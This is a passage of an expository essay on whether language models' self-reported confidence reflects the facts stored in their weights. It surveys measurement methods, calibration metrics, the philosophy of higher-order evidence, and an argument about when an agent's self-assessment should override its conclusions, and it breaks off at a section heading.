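# Whether a language model's self-reported confidence tracks its stored information

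## What does it mean for stated confidence to be grounded?

A language model can give an estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct, which researchers call verbal, verbalized, self-reported or stated confidence. Suppose a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it answers "Oasis" with a stated confidence of 95%. Oasis is correct, but the 95% is a separate claim. The person asking could use it to decide whether to look the answer up, provided that the number depends on how much information the model has about the Boardwalk. It might instead depend on other things, such as the fame of the band or the wording of the question, or the model might give 95% for nearly every answer.

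A language model picks up facts through training on large amounts of text, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. The trained model then writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it has to guess the next token. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this as the basic reason models make things up.

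A language model stores what it has learned about the world as associations in its weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealized case in which a model completes "Michael Jordan plays." The network represents each word as a bundle of features, each present to some degree. An attention head copies the "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan." The next component combines the two into a single feature for the person, and the weights attached to that feature activate others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player." Another attention head carries these to the end of the sentence, where "basketball" becomes the likely next word. The link to basketball comes from the weights, since it isn't in the prompt. Beckmann notes that training can also produce false associations, which the network retrieves by the same steps. Where facts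 are stored seems to differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates them mostly in early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, and more in the attention components in the Qwen models.

The same process produces the "95%." When a prompt asks for a percentage, the model will give one whether or not its weights hold any information about the Boardwalk. People often write about how sure they are, so a model has plenty of text to draw on to produce a number that looks reasonable.

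### Three measures of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, prompts the model for its best guess and a confidence percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its own earlier answer and has it choose from ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) through "Likely" (60 to 70%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) converts each phrase to the midpoint of its range, so "Almost certain" counts as 95%. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown a finished answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "true".

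Researchers can measure token probability without asking the model how confident it is. Before producing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible token, and a researcher with access can read the values for the tokens in the answer. If "Oasis" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Multiplying penalizes long answers, so some researchers adjust for length, for instance by taking the geometric mean, which here is 0.85. But the probability is for a specific wording, so a model that always names the same band, sometimes as "Oasis" and sometimes as "the band Oasis," will divide its probability between the two. Kumaran's group points out that these values are also hidden from outsiders in most deployed models. This is a large part of why researchers turned to stated confidence.

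Sampling agreement works without such access. Researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* asks each question 100 times. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) uses ten attempts and has a language model decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The count depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's word choices are.

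These scores often disagree. Across 30 experimental conditions, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence shifted with the format of the request. Sampling agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones), but used roughly ten times the compute. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence did better than sampling agreement, though they used a small set of trivia questions and only three extra answers per question. In four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all the sampled answers agreed. Repeated samples come from the same weights, so a model can repeat a false association every time. *Same Answer,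 Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method of comparison can also determine whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even when the answers are identical.

### The counterfactual test

A model's stated confidence is grounded when it depends on stored information about the question and would be lower without that information. Stored information is whatever the model can recall from its weights without the prompt supplying it.

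To test whether the confidence in "Oasis, 95%" was grounded, we can imagine a copy of the model that is identical except that its weights hold nothing linking any band to the Boardwalk. Asked the same question, the copy will still name a band, perhaps even Oasis, and give a number. If it gives 50%, the original 95% depended heavily on the stored fact. If it also gives 95%, the number was ungrounded in both models, even though the original had the fact and answered correctly. Grounding comes in degrees, since the copy might give 85%, which would mean the original number depended on the fact only a little. Confidence can also be grounded in partial information. A model without the fact itself may have stored that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester and that Oasis came from Manchester, which is enough to support a good guess with moderate confidence.

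Someone who trusts an answer because of a stated confidence of 95% is treating that number as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good the speaker's evidence is. An ungrounded number cannot provide such evidence, however often the answers are right.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a similar condition on a model's reports about its internal state. The report has to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. An accurate report can fail this condition. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise uses the word "introspection" only for self-reports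 that are causally connected to the state they describe.

Grounding is a weaker requirement than introspection. For introspection, Lindsey also requires that the influence run inside the network, so that the model is not inferring its state from its own earlier output, and that the network register the state before putting it into words. A stated confidence of 95% can be grounded without meeting either condition. A model could reread its answer, "Oasis," compare it with what it has stored about the band, and produce a number that would still drop if the stored fact were removed.

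It is difficult to remove one fact from a network without changing anything else, so most of the evidence comes from other comparisons. Researchers compare questions whose answers a model has stored with questions whose answers it hasn't, or they supply missing information in the prompt. Lindsey added the activity pattern for a known concept directly to the network and checked whether the model reported it. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the model's reports depend causally, to some extent, on its internal activity, but an artificially added concept is very different from a stored fact.

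### Grounding and correctness

Whether a model has stored a fact and whether it answers correctly are separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has stored the fact** | Successful recall | Failed recall |
| **The model has not stored the fact** | Lucky guess | Plain ignorance, or a stored misconception |

A lucky guess makes stated confidence look better grounded than it is. The copy with no Boardwalk fact might answer "Oasis" only because Oasis is a famous band, and add "95%." A grader would then record a correct answer with suitably high confidence.

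If the training text repeated a falsehood often enough, the model may retrieve it and report 95% confidence. A grader would record overconfidence, but the number may well be grounded, because it would fall if the false association were removed. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the correct fact and by how certain it is. Its category of "uninformed guess" covers both memorized misinformation and confident invention. That grouping is reasonable enough for predicting errors, but assessing grounding requires separating the two, because only memorized misinformation provides stored information for the confidence to depend on.

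Failed recall is common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), the source of the Boardwalk question, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model, shown the original article up to the point where the fact appears, could supply it in more than half of its gradable attempts. It counted a fact as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two asking from each direction (which band first played at the Boardwalk, and where Oasis first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third without writing out any reasoning first, and 11 to 12% with reasoning. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without reasoning but had not stored it, so lucky guesses had little effect on the results. But the researchers had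 picked facts that are hard to guess and required success on four questions, safeguards that a multiple-choice test scored once lacks.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports failures of the same kind on questions that ask a model to choose between two candidates. In one configuration of Claude, about 61% of the wrong choices were on questions where the model gave both deciding facts correctly when asked for them directly. Low confidence in such an answer would predict the error well but poorly reflect what the model has stored.

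Most studies nonetheless score confidence against correctness, because answer keys exist for questions but not for the contents of the weights. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) calls this dependence on correctness a critical limitation of research on hallucination, the field's word for false or unsupported output. Simhi's team concede that it is unclear whether existing methods capture what a model has stored. They check their own judgments of which facts the model has indirectly, by pushing the network's internal activity toward correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% where they had judged that the model had the fact, and by less than 8% where they had judged that it did not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a cheaper method that treats knowledge as accessible if any tested rephrasing or setting produces a correct answer, though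 a single lucky guess could satisfy this rule. Calderon and colleagues use a stricter procedure, which costs around $500 per frontier model.

Errors in an answer key can make a model look overconfident, because some of its confident correct answers are marked wrong. When Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent mistake by hand, one model's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. In one case, the reference answer for the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors was ten, but the model had correctly answered eight.

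Correctness is also partly a matter of chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish the correctness of one answer from the model's success rate on the question, the share of right answers over unlimited attempts. Write s for the confidence, μ for the success rate, and C for the result of one attempt, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Then the average squared error against single answers splits in two:

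E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The last term measures random variation in which answer the model happens to give. If a model gets a question right half the time and states 50% confidence, its confidence matches its success rate, but its average squared error against single answers is still 0.25. Using the success rate instead of single answers removes this variation, but a high success rate doesn't show that the model has stored the answer. A model that always guesses the most famous band will be right every time on some questions.

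### Calibration and AUROC

Nearly every study of confidence reports calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually summarize it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

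Suppose a model gives ten answers, and six are right. If it states 90% for all ten, the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie. Now suppose it states 60% for the six right answers and 50% for the four wrong ones. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the calibration is worse. The answers at 60% were all right, a gap of 0.40, and the answers at 50% were all wrong, a gap of 0.50, so the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.44. If the model states 60% for all ten, the ECE is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

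Real results are usually less tidy. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. Meyer's group compared several scores on the same 99 trivia questions:

| Score | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
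| Agreement with three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

With only nine and eight errors, small differences here mean little. DeepSeek's P(True) scores do show good ranking with poor calibration. They averaged 0.78, which was too low for an accuracy of 0.91, but most right answers still scored higher than most wrong ones.

Neither score measures what the model has stored. A lucky guess raises measured accuracy just as a recalled fact does, and a model could reach a high AUROC by recognizing which questions are easy for everyone, without checking its own stored information.

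Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study that shaped much of the later work. They had models grade their own answers using P(True), and trained them to give a second score, P(IK), for "I know," before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that would be correct. Their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a story-completion test. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the researchers put an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt. This is close to the counterfactual test in reverse, except that the researchers added the information to the prompt and left the weights unchanged. To separate a model's own knowledge from the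 general difficulty of a question, they compared two models of the same design trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41; on questions that only B answered correctly, B's was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The score therefore carried some information about the particular model, though gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 are small. Models with further training as assistants looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

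*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy before training (r = 0.04), and that the models' confidence estimates correlated strongly with accuracy after training (r = 0.73). The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models answered in words, while the researchers read the trained estimates from internal activity. The two models in Meyer's study had no special training but ranked their answers far better than r = 0.04 would suggest, so how well confidence tracks accuracy before training evidently varies a good deal with the model and the questions.

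## Is an expression of certainty higher-order evidence?

Philosophers usually introduce higher-order evidence with a case called Hypoxia. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She calculates from her gauges, dials and maps that she does. Her reasoning is correct, and the readings support her conclusion to degree 0.99. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs pilots' reasoning while leaving them feeling perfectly clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

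The gauges and maps are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether Aisha has enough fuel. The altitude is higher-order evidence. It bears on whether she reasoned well from her readings, not on how much fuel is in the tank. It would seem reckless for her to head out over the Pacific still 99% confident, even though the readings support her conclusion as strongly as before.

Ordinary evidence can also weaken a belief without supporting the opposite belief. Suppose a wall looks red, and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp doesn't show that the wall is some other color, but you can no longer rely on how the wall looks. Philosophers call this undercutting. Learning about the lamp gives you no reason to think you reasoned badly earlier, whereas the altitude gives Aisha a reason to think she reasoned badly in her calculation.

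In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) points out another difference. The force of higher-order evidence often depends on who is doing the thinking. Suppose someone solves a simple logic puzzle, then learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing any impairment. They should become much less confident in their answer. A friend who knows all the same facts but didn't drink the coffee has no reason to. The red lamp, by contrast, gives everyone who looks at the wall the same reason for doubt.

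### Three responses to higher-order doubt

Feldman, Christensen and Horowitz hold that higher-order evidence can defeat a first-order belief, so on their view Aisha should become much less confident about the fuel. In support, Christensen imagines that the drugged person has worked out a dose for a critical patient, and asks whether that person could acceptably write the prescription without having anyone check it. If not, the news about the drug must have lowered how confident the person can reasonably be in the dose.

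The drugged person could argue that their answer is plainly correct, that the drug makes nearly everyone it affects answer wrongly, and that they must therefore be among the immune 20%. But people who are impaired could argue the same way, with as much conviction. To block this argument, Christensen says that the person must "bracket" their original reasons, setting them aside at least to some extent. The drawback is that someone who is immune, and who correctly saw that the answer follows from the puzzle, has to give up confidence in a conclusion that their evidence guarantees.

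In *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), Titelbaum defends the opposite response, that the correct conclusion from the first-order evidence stands. He argues for the Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." His argument starts from the principle that rationality forbids having an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose misleading evidence could make it rational for Aisha to believe that rationality forbids a belief that it in fact requires of her. She would then violate the principle by keeping the belief and the requirement by dropping it. Titelbaum concludes that evidence can never make such a mistake rational. Someone who has reasoned correctly may therefore keep the conclusion, even when an equally capable person disagrees.

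This protects good reasoning, but it seems dogmatic to tell Aisha that she may ignore her altitude. Field (2019) also questions the thesis itself in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*. A belief on any other subject can be both rational and false, so it would be surprising if beliefs about rationality could not be.

In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* (2020), Lasonen-Aarnio argues that evidence can be misleading about itself, just as it can be misleading about anything else. Aisha's readings make it likely that she has enough fuel, while her altitude makes it likely that she has misjudged what the readings support. If she follows all her evidence, she will believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence doesn't justify this belief. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this combination, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia, can be rational. In an earlier paper, *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of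 Defeat* (2014), she argues that allowing higher-order evidence to defeat beliefs also causes problems, because it can result in the correct rules requiring someone both to believe something and to suspend judgment on it.

She agrees that something is wrong with an akratic thinker, but places the fault in the thinker's dispositions. A pilot who keeps her conclusion despite a credible warning will also tend to keep it when the warning is right.

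Horowitz objects that akratic beliefs would permit absurd reasoning. Aisha could make many such calculations, use her own conclusions to count each one as a success, and build an excellent track record that seems to show she was never impaired. Akrasia can also lead to strange actions. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting describes a detective who believes that the butler is innocent but also that this belief is irrational. The detective decides to release the butler, then advises colleagues to prevent the release.

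These objections to akrasia are strong in ordinary cases, but the claim that it is always irrational now looks doubtful. *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) offers several families of counterexamples, and Christensen, a leading defender of defeat, has come to argue in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational.

### What a hearer can learn from "certain"

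Nearly all of this literature is about doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges the imbalance and says that defeat and confirmation "go hand in hand." If Aisha discovers that her altimeter is faulty and that she is flying low, she can regain her confidence without learning anything new about the fuel. An expression of certainty is supposed to provide this kind of confirmation.

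Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, give an example in which learning about the strength of your evidence should raise your confidence in the conclusion. You know there are wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office, but you're unsure how strongly they support the idea that he carves wood there, since he might have brought them in on his boots. If you then learn that the shavings are strong evidence of carving, because they hardly ever stick to boots, you should become more confident that he carves there.

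Hedden and Dorst also argue against sorting whole pieces of evidence into first-order and higher-order, because one piece can support a conclusion in both ways. For example, in the answer "Oasis, and I'm certain", the word "Oasis" is direct testimony about who played at the Boardwalk. The claim of certainty supports the same answer indirectly, by suggesting that the speaker has strong evidence for it.

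A hearer who asks a model about the Boardwalk is in a simpler position than Aisha. Aisha has her own readings and has to decide how far to trust her reasoning about them, but the hearer may know nothing about the club and so have no first-order reasons to set aside. The three views therefore hardly conflict here. Even Titelbaum's thesis concerns only mistakes about what rationality requires, whereas whether a model has stored a fact is an ordinary empirical question that anyone can be reasonably mistaken about. The hearer mainly needs to know how closely the model's expressions of certainty follow what it has stored.

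The model's expressions of certainty might instead follow how often it is right. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes evidence that a way of forming opinions is reliable from evidence that it is rational. Someone who believes a textbook without knowing it is full of fabrications has rational but unreliable opinions. Someone who believes every word of an apparent crackpot who really can see the future has reliable but irrational ones.

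Models can have similar mismatches. A memorized misconception resembles the textbook case, because the model's confidence fits what it has stored but its answer is wrong. A model that confidently names the most famous band every time, and is usually right, is more like the believer in the crackpot. Its record of correct answers is evidence of reliability, which is enough for many purposes, but the record would be a poor guide to questions where the answer is an obscure band.

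#### A worked example

Suppose that a hearer gives a 0.70 chance to the model having stored the fact, before finding out how sure the model is. Let S mean that the model has stored the fact, and C that it describes itself as certain. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance:

P(S | C) = P(C | S) × P(S) / [P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)]

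The result depends on how often the model claims certainty when it has stored a fact and how often it does so when it hasn't. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | "Certain" when stored | "Certain" when not stored | Chance of storage after "certain" | Chance of storage without "certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitually certain | 95% | 80% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
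| Prompted to sound certain | 99% | 99% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the habitually certain model, the calculation is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.240), or about 0.73, so hearing "certain" barely changes the hearer's view. The selective model claims certainty less often about facts it has stored, but its claims are much stronger evidence because it makes them four times as often when it has stored the fact as when it hasn't. For the habitually certain model, that ratio is only about 1.2. When a prompt pushes both rates to 99%, the ratio is 1 and the hearer learns nothing from a claim of certainty.

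When either the habitually certain model or the selective one leaves out "certain", the probability that it has stored the fact drops to 0.37, because each model leaves the word out four times as often when it hasn't stored the fact. But the habitually certain model leaves it out of fewer than 10% of its answers, so its users rarely get this warning, while the selective model leaves it out of 38%.

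These are the chances that the model has stored the fact, which differ from the chance that its answer is right. Suppose the selective model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has stored a fact and 20% of the time when it hasn't, and that its claims of certainty carry no information about which answers are right beyond what they indicate about whether the fact is stored. A claim of certainty then raises the chance of a right answer from 0.69 to 0.83.

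#### Three conditions

An expression of certainty is evidence that a model has stored a fact only if the model expresses certainty more often when it has stored the fact than when it hasn't. In the example, P(C | S) has to be greater than P(C | not S). High confidence in stored facts isn't enough, as the model with the 99% rates shows.

The expression must also add to what the hearer can already tell from the question and the answer. Suppose a model names a band in 80% of cases where it has stored the fact and in 20% of cases where it hasn't, and otherwise says it doesn't know. Whenever it names a band, it adds that it is certain. It claims certainty at the same rates as the selective model, but for anyone who has read the name "Oasis", the probability that the model has stored the fact is already 0.90, and the word "certain" doesn't change it. A model that claims certainty about every famous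 subject also tells the hearer little. Models probably store more facts about famous subjects, so the claims would correlate with storage to some extent, but a hearer can usually tell from the question that a subject is famous.

Finally, the expression must not depend on cues unrelated to stored information, such as an instruction to sound confident. A hearer who knows about the instruction can ignore the word "certain" and stay at 0.70. A hearer who assumes the model is still selective will move to 0.90 without good reason. If the hearer thinks there is an even chance that the selective model has been given such an instruction, the average rates of saying "certain" are 89.5% when the information is stored and 59.5% when it is not. The word then raises the chance of storage only to 0.78, which is less than half the increase it would produce if the hearer ruled out the instruction. Fluent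 wording is harder to classify, because it is an irrelevant cue only to the extent that it doesn't track what the model has stored.

All three conditions are about rates that researchers can estimate over many questions, while the counterfactual test is about whether a single confidence rating would have been lower without the stored fact. A model could meet the conditions through a hidden property that happens to accompany stored facts, but this becomes less plausible as researchers rule out more of the obvious properties.

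### When a model assesses itself

A model can also act on its own assessment of its answer. For example, a developer might build an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) to review its conclusions and withdraw any that it rates as poorly supported.

An agent's report of its own certainty may not tell the agent anything. Christensen discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which Alice and Ben have the same evidence, and Alice tells Ben what she concludes from it. Ben can use her conclusion to check his own thinking, but Alice can't use it to check hers. Likewise, if a model's answer and its stated confidence drew on exactly the same information in the same way, the model couldn't use the confidence as an independent check on the answer. If they drew on different information, the confidence could be useful, but it might also be based on less information than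 the answer.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an agent that is looking for security vulnerabilities in a software library. The agent concludes, by a sound inference from the source code, that an attacker could exploit a function. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent has no way of knowing that. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. The agent is akratic because it keeps its conclusion anyway.

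An agent could resolve the conflict by withdrawing any conclusion that fails its self-assessment, a rule Agolli calls the veto. A ban on akrasia doesn't by itself support this rule, because the agent could drop its negative judgment instead. Those who think that higher-order evidence defeats belief would have the agent give up the conclusion. Titelbaum's view implies that the agent should drop the negative judgment, and Lasonen-Aarnio's view allows the agent to keep both.

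#### The case for deferring

The strongest objection to Agolli's position is a defense of the veto that doesn't depend on this dispute. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones has to treat them all alike. If most warnings are accurate, it will do better by always giving way than by always holding firm. Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar point about people. To hold firm only when a warning is misleading, a person would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. She thinks humans can't normally do this. Agolli concedes that the case against the veto fails if the same is true of artificial agents.

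Agolli's reply relies on a distinction between three ways a system can have information. A system *contains* information if someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it. It *uses* information if that information affects which conclusions it reaches and which of them it keeps when challenged. Information is *available to self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. We tend to assume that people can draw on whatever sensitivity they have to their own errors when they assess their reasoning. Language models may be different, since there is evidence that they contain signals about their errors that their reports don't reflect.

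Agolli calls an agent dissociated if it uses a signal about whether its reasoning was sound to decide which conclusions to keep when someone challenges them, but its self-assessment has no access to that signal or to any record of how well those decisions have turned out. Such an agent can be sensitive to errors that don't show up in its self-assessment.

#### A thousand warnings

To compare the policies, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions came from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a defective one, and scores nothing for giving one up. Always deferring to the warning scores 0 and never deferring scores 100 − 900 = −800, so without further information the agent should defer.

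Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, for a score of 50. This is a higher score than deferring gives, even though the warnings are no less accurate than before.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment its own cue, such as a favorable result from a fallible check of the inference. The self-assessment approves a conclusion when the cue is present and rejects it when the cue is absent.

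| Internal signal | Self-assessment's cue | Sound | Defective | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Agent keeps, self-assessment approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Agent keeps, self-assessment rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Agent gives up, self-assessment approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Agent gives up, self-assessment rejects |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, approving 40 sound ones and rejecting 880 defective ones. But the veto makes a difference only to the 101 conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. Imposing the veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment does badly on these cases because the agent has a good sign of soundness that isn't available to the self-assessment. Its accuracy over all 1,000 cases therefore doesn't show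 that it should override the agent.

The rejections are still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 approved ones. Suppose the agent scores reports in the same way, and verifying a conclusion before reporting it deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 rejected conclusions unverified would score 13, while verifying them and reporting only the sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Verifying the approved conclusions would lower the score, because so few of them are defective. The agent does best by keeping the rejected conclusions in its reasoning and verifying them before it reports them.

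#### What should replace the veto?

Agolli contrasts the security agent with an auditing agent that concludes, from two ledger entries with the same identifier, that someone paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The auditor's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the auditor keeps it. Both agents hold a conclusion that their self-assessment rejects, but the auditor should drop its conclusion, while the security agent needs a better-informed self-assessment, so the conflict alone doesn't show which remedy is appropriate.

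For the same reason, Agolli opposes training an agent only to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent could learn to approve whatever it has already concluded, and its self-assessments would then no longer work as a check.

Agolli instead proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection justifies examining the conclusion more closely, but doesn't automatically justify withdrawing it. The self-assessment should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this helps the agent tell sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Developers should also give the self-assessment access to the information the agent already uses, while preserving independent checks that can disagree with the agent. A rejection may have more authority over actions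 than over beliefs. It can be a good reason to describe a finding as contested, or to delay an irreversible step, even when the agent is right to keep believing its conclusion.

The worked example shows that the veto can do harm, but that result depends heavily on a very good signal. With these scores and warnings that are 90% accurate, following the signal beats deferring only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in defective ones. Agolli's is 19 times as likely. A signal present in 80% of sound cases and 10% of defective ones would also seem impressive, but the agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 90 defective ones. It would score −10 and would have done better to defer.

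No one has shown that any current model has a signal this good. Agolli points out that existing studies measure whether answers are correct, while the argument depends on a signal of whether reasoning is sound, and flawed reasoning can reach a true conclusion. The studies also don't show that such a signal guides a model after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment. For now, the case for deferring holds for any agent that hasn't passed a test for this kind of signal, though the example shows what the test should measure.

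The same argument applies to factual recall, with stored facts in place of sound reasoning. If a model answers "Oasis" but states only 30% confidence, that is a good reason to look the answer up. To decide whether the model should withdraw such answers automatically, a developer would need to know how often they come from stored facts, which can't be determined from the overall accuracy of the model's confidence scores.

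### Do models have degrees of belief?

One might object that an agent can't be akratic unless it has beliefs, and that a model can produce a conclusion in response to one prompt and criticize it in response to another without believing either. Agolli suggests changing the internal signal while holding the warning fixed, to see whether the agent's decision to keep its conclusion changes while its self-assessment stays the same. Researchers would then change the evaluator's record while holding the signal fixed, to see whether the self-assessment changes while the decision stays the same. Both results together would be good evidence that the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds. Agolli adds that the argument against the veto works even if these apparent attitudes are only the outputs of two processes.

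Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether models have credences, or degrees of belief, at all. They argue that researchers who describe a model as 75% confident generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and worry that a model might only imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real degree of confidence to report or misreport.

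Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside models' own reports, because training teaches models to mimic human language. A better argument would be that credences best explain something models can do. Researchers can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement it is processing is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model has a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees.

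Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not reveal them. A model produces its stated confidence by random sampling, so it may give 75% on one attempt and a different number on the next. How often its sampled answers agree depends on the temperature and other settings the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest settings that would avoid this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect a credence.

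Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they apply to words while credences apply to propositions. Suppose we ask a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and treat the probability of "Yes" as its credence that he did. "Sure" and "absolutely" mean the same thing, so we should add their probabilities. Some probability will also go to irrelevant words such as "triangle," so we might count only the words that mean yes or no. But "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question can also change all these probabilities.

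This is a convincing objection to treating the probability of a word as a degree of belief. The randomness of stated confidence seems less serious. If a model sometimes claims certainty by chance, its claims are weaker evidence that it has stored a fact, but they are still evidence as long as it makes them more often when it has stored the fact than when it hasn't. Keeling and Street allow that many reports taken together might indicate a credence. The case that models have credences has also become stronger since they wrote. Agolli cites *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which found that internal representations of confidence drive models' decisions about whether to answer, and credences are supposed to help explain behavior.

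A reader can use a model's stated confidence as evidence without knowing whether the model has degrees of belief. A fuel gauge has no beliefs about the tank, but its reading is evidence because it depends on how much fuel there is. A stated confidence of 95% can be evidence in the same way if it depends on what the model has stored. If models have no degrees of belief, a model that states 95% confidence can't be lying about how sure it is, but the number can still mislead a reader.

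## Can a model tell which facts it has stored?

A model's stated confidence can track its knowledge only if its internal activity differs between questions whose answers it has stored and those whose answers it hasn't. Researchers have looked for this difference by examining and altering that activity, and by giving models choices on which they do better if they can tell what they know.

### Directions for known and unknown names

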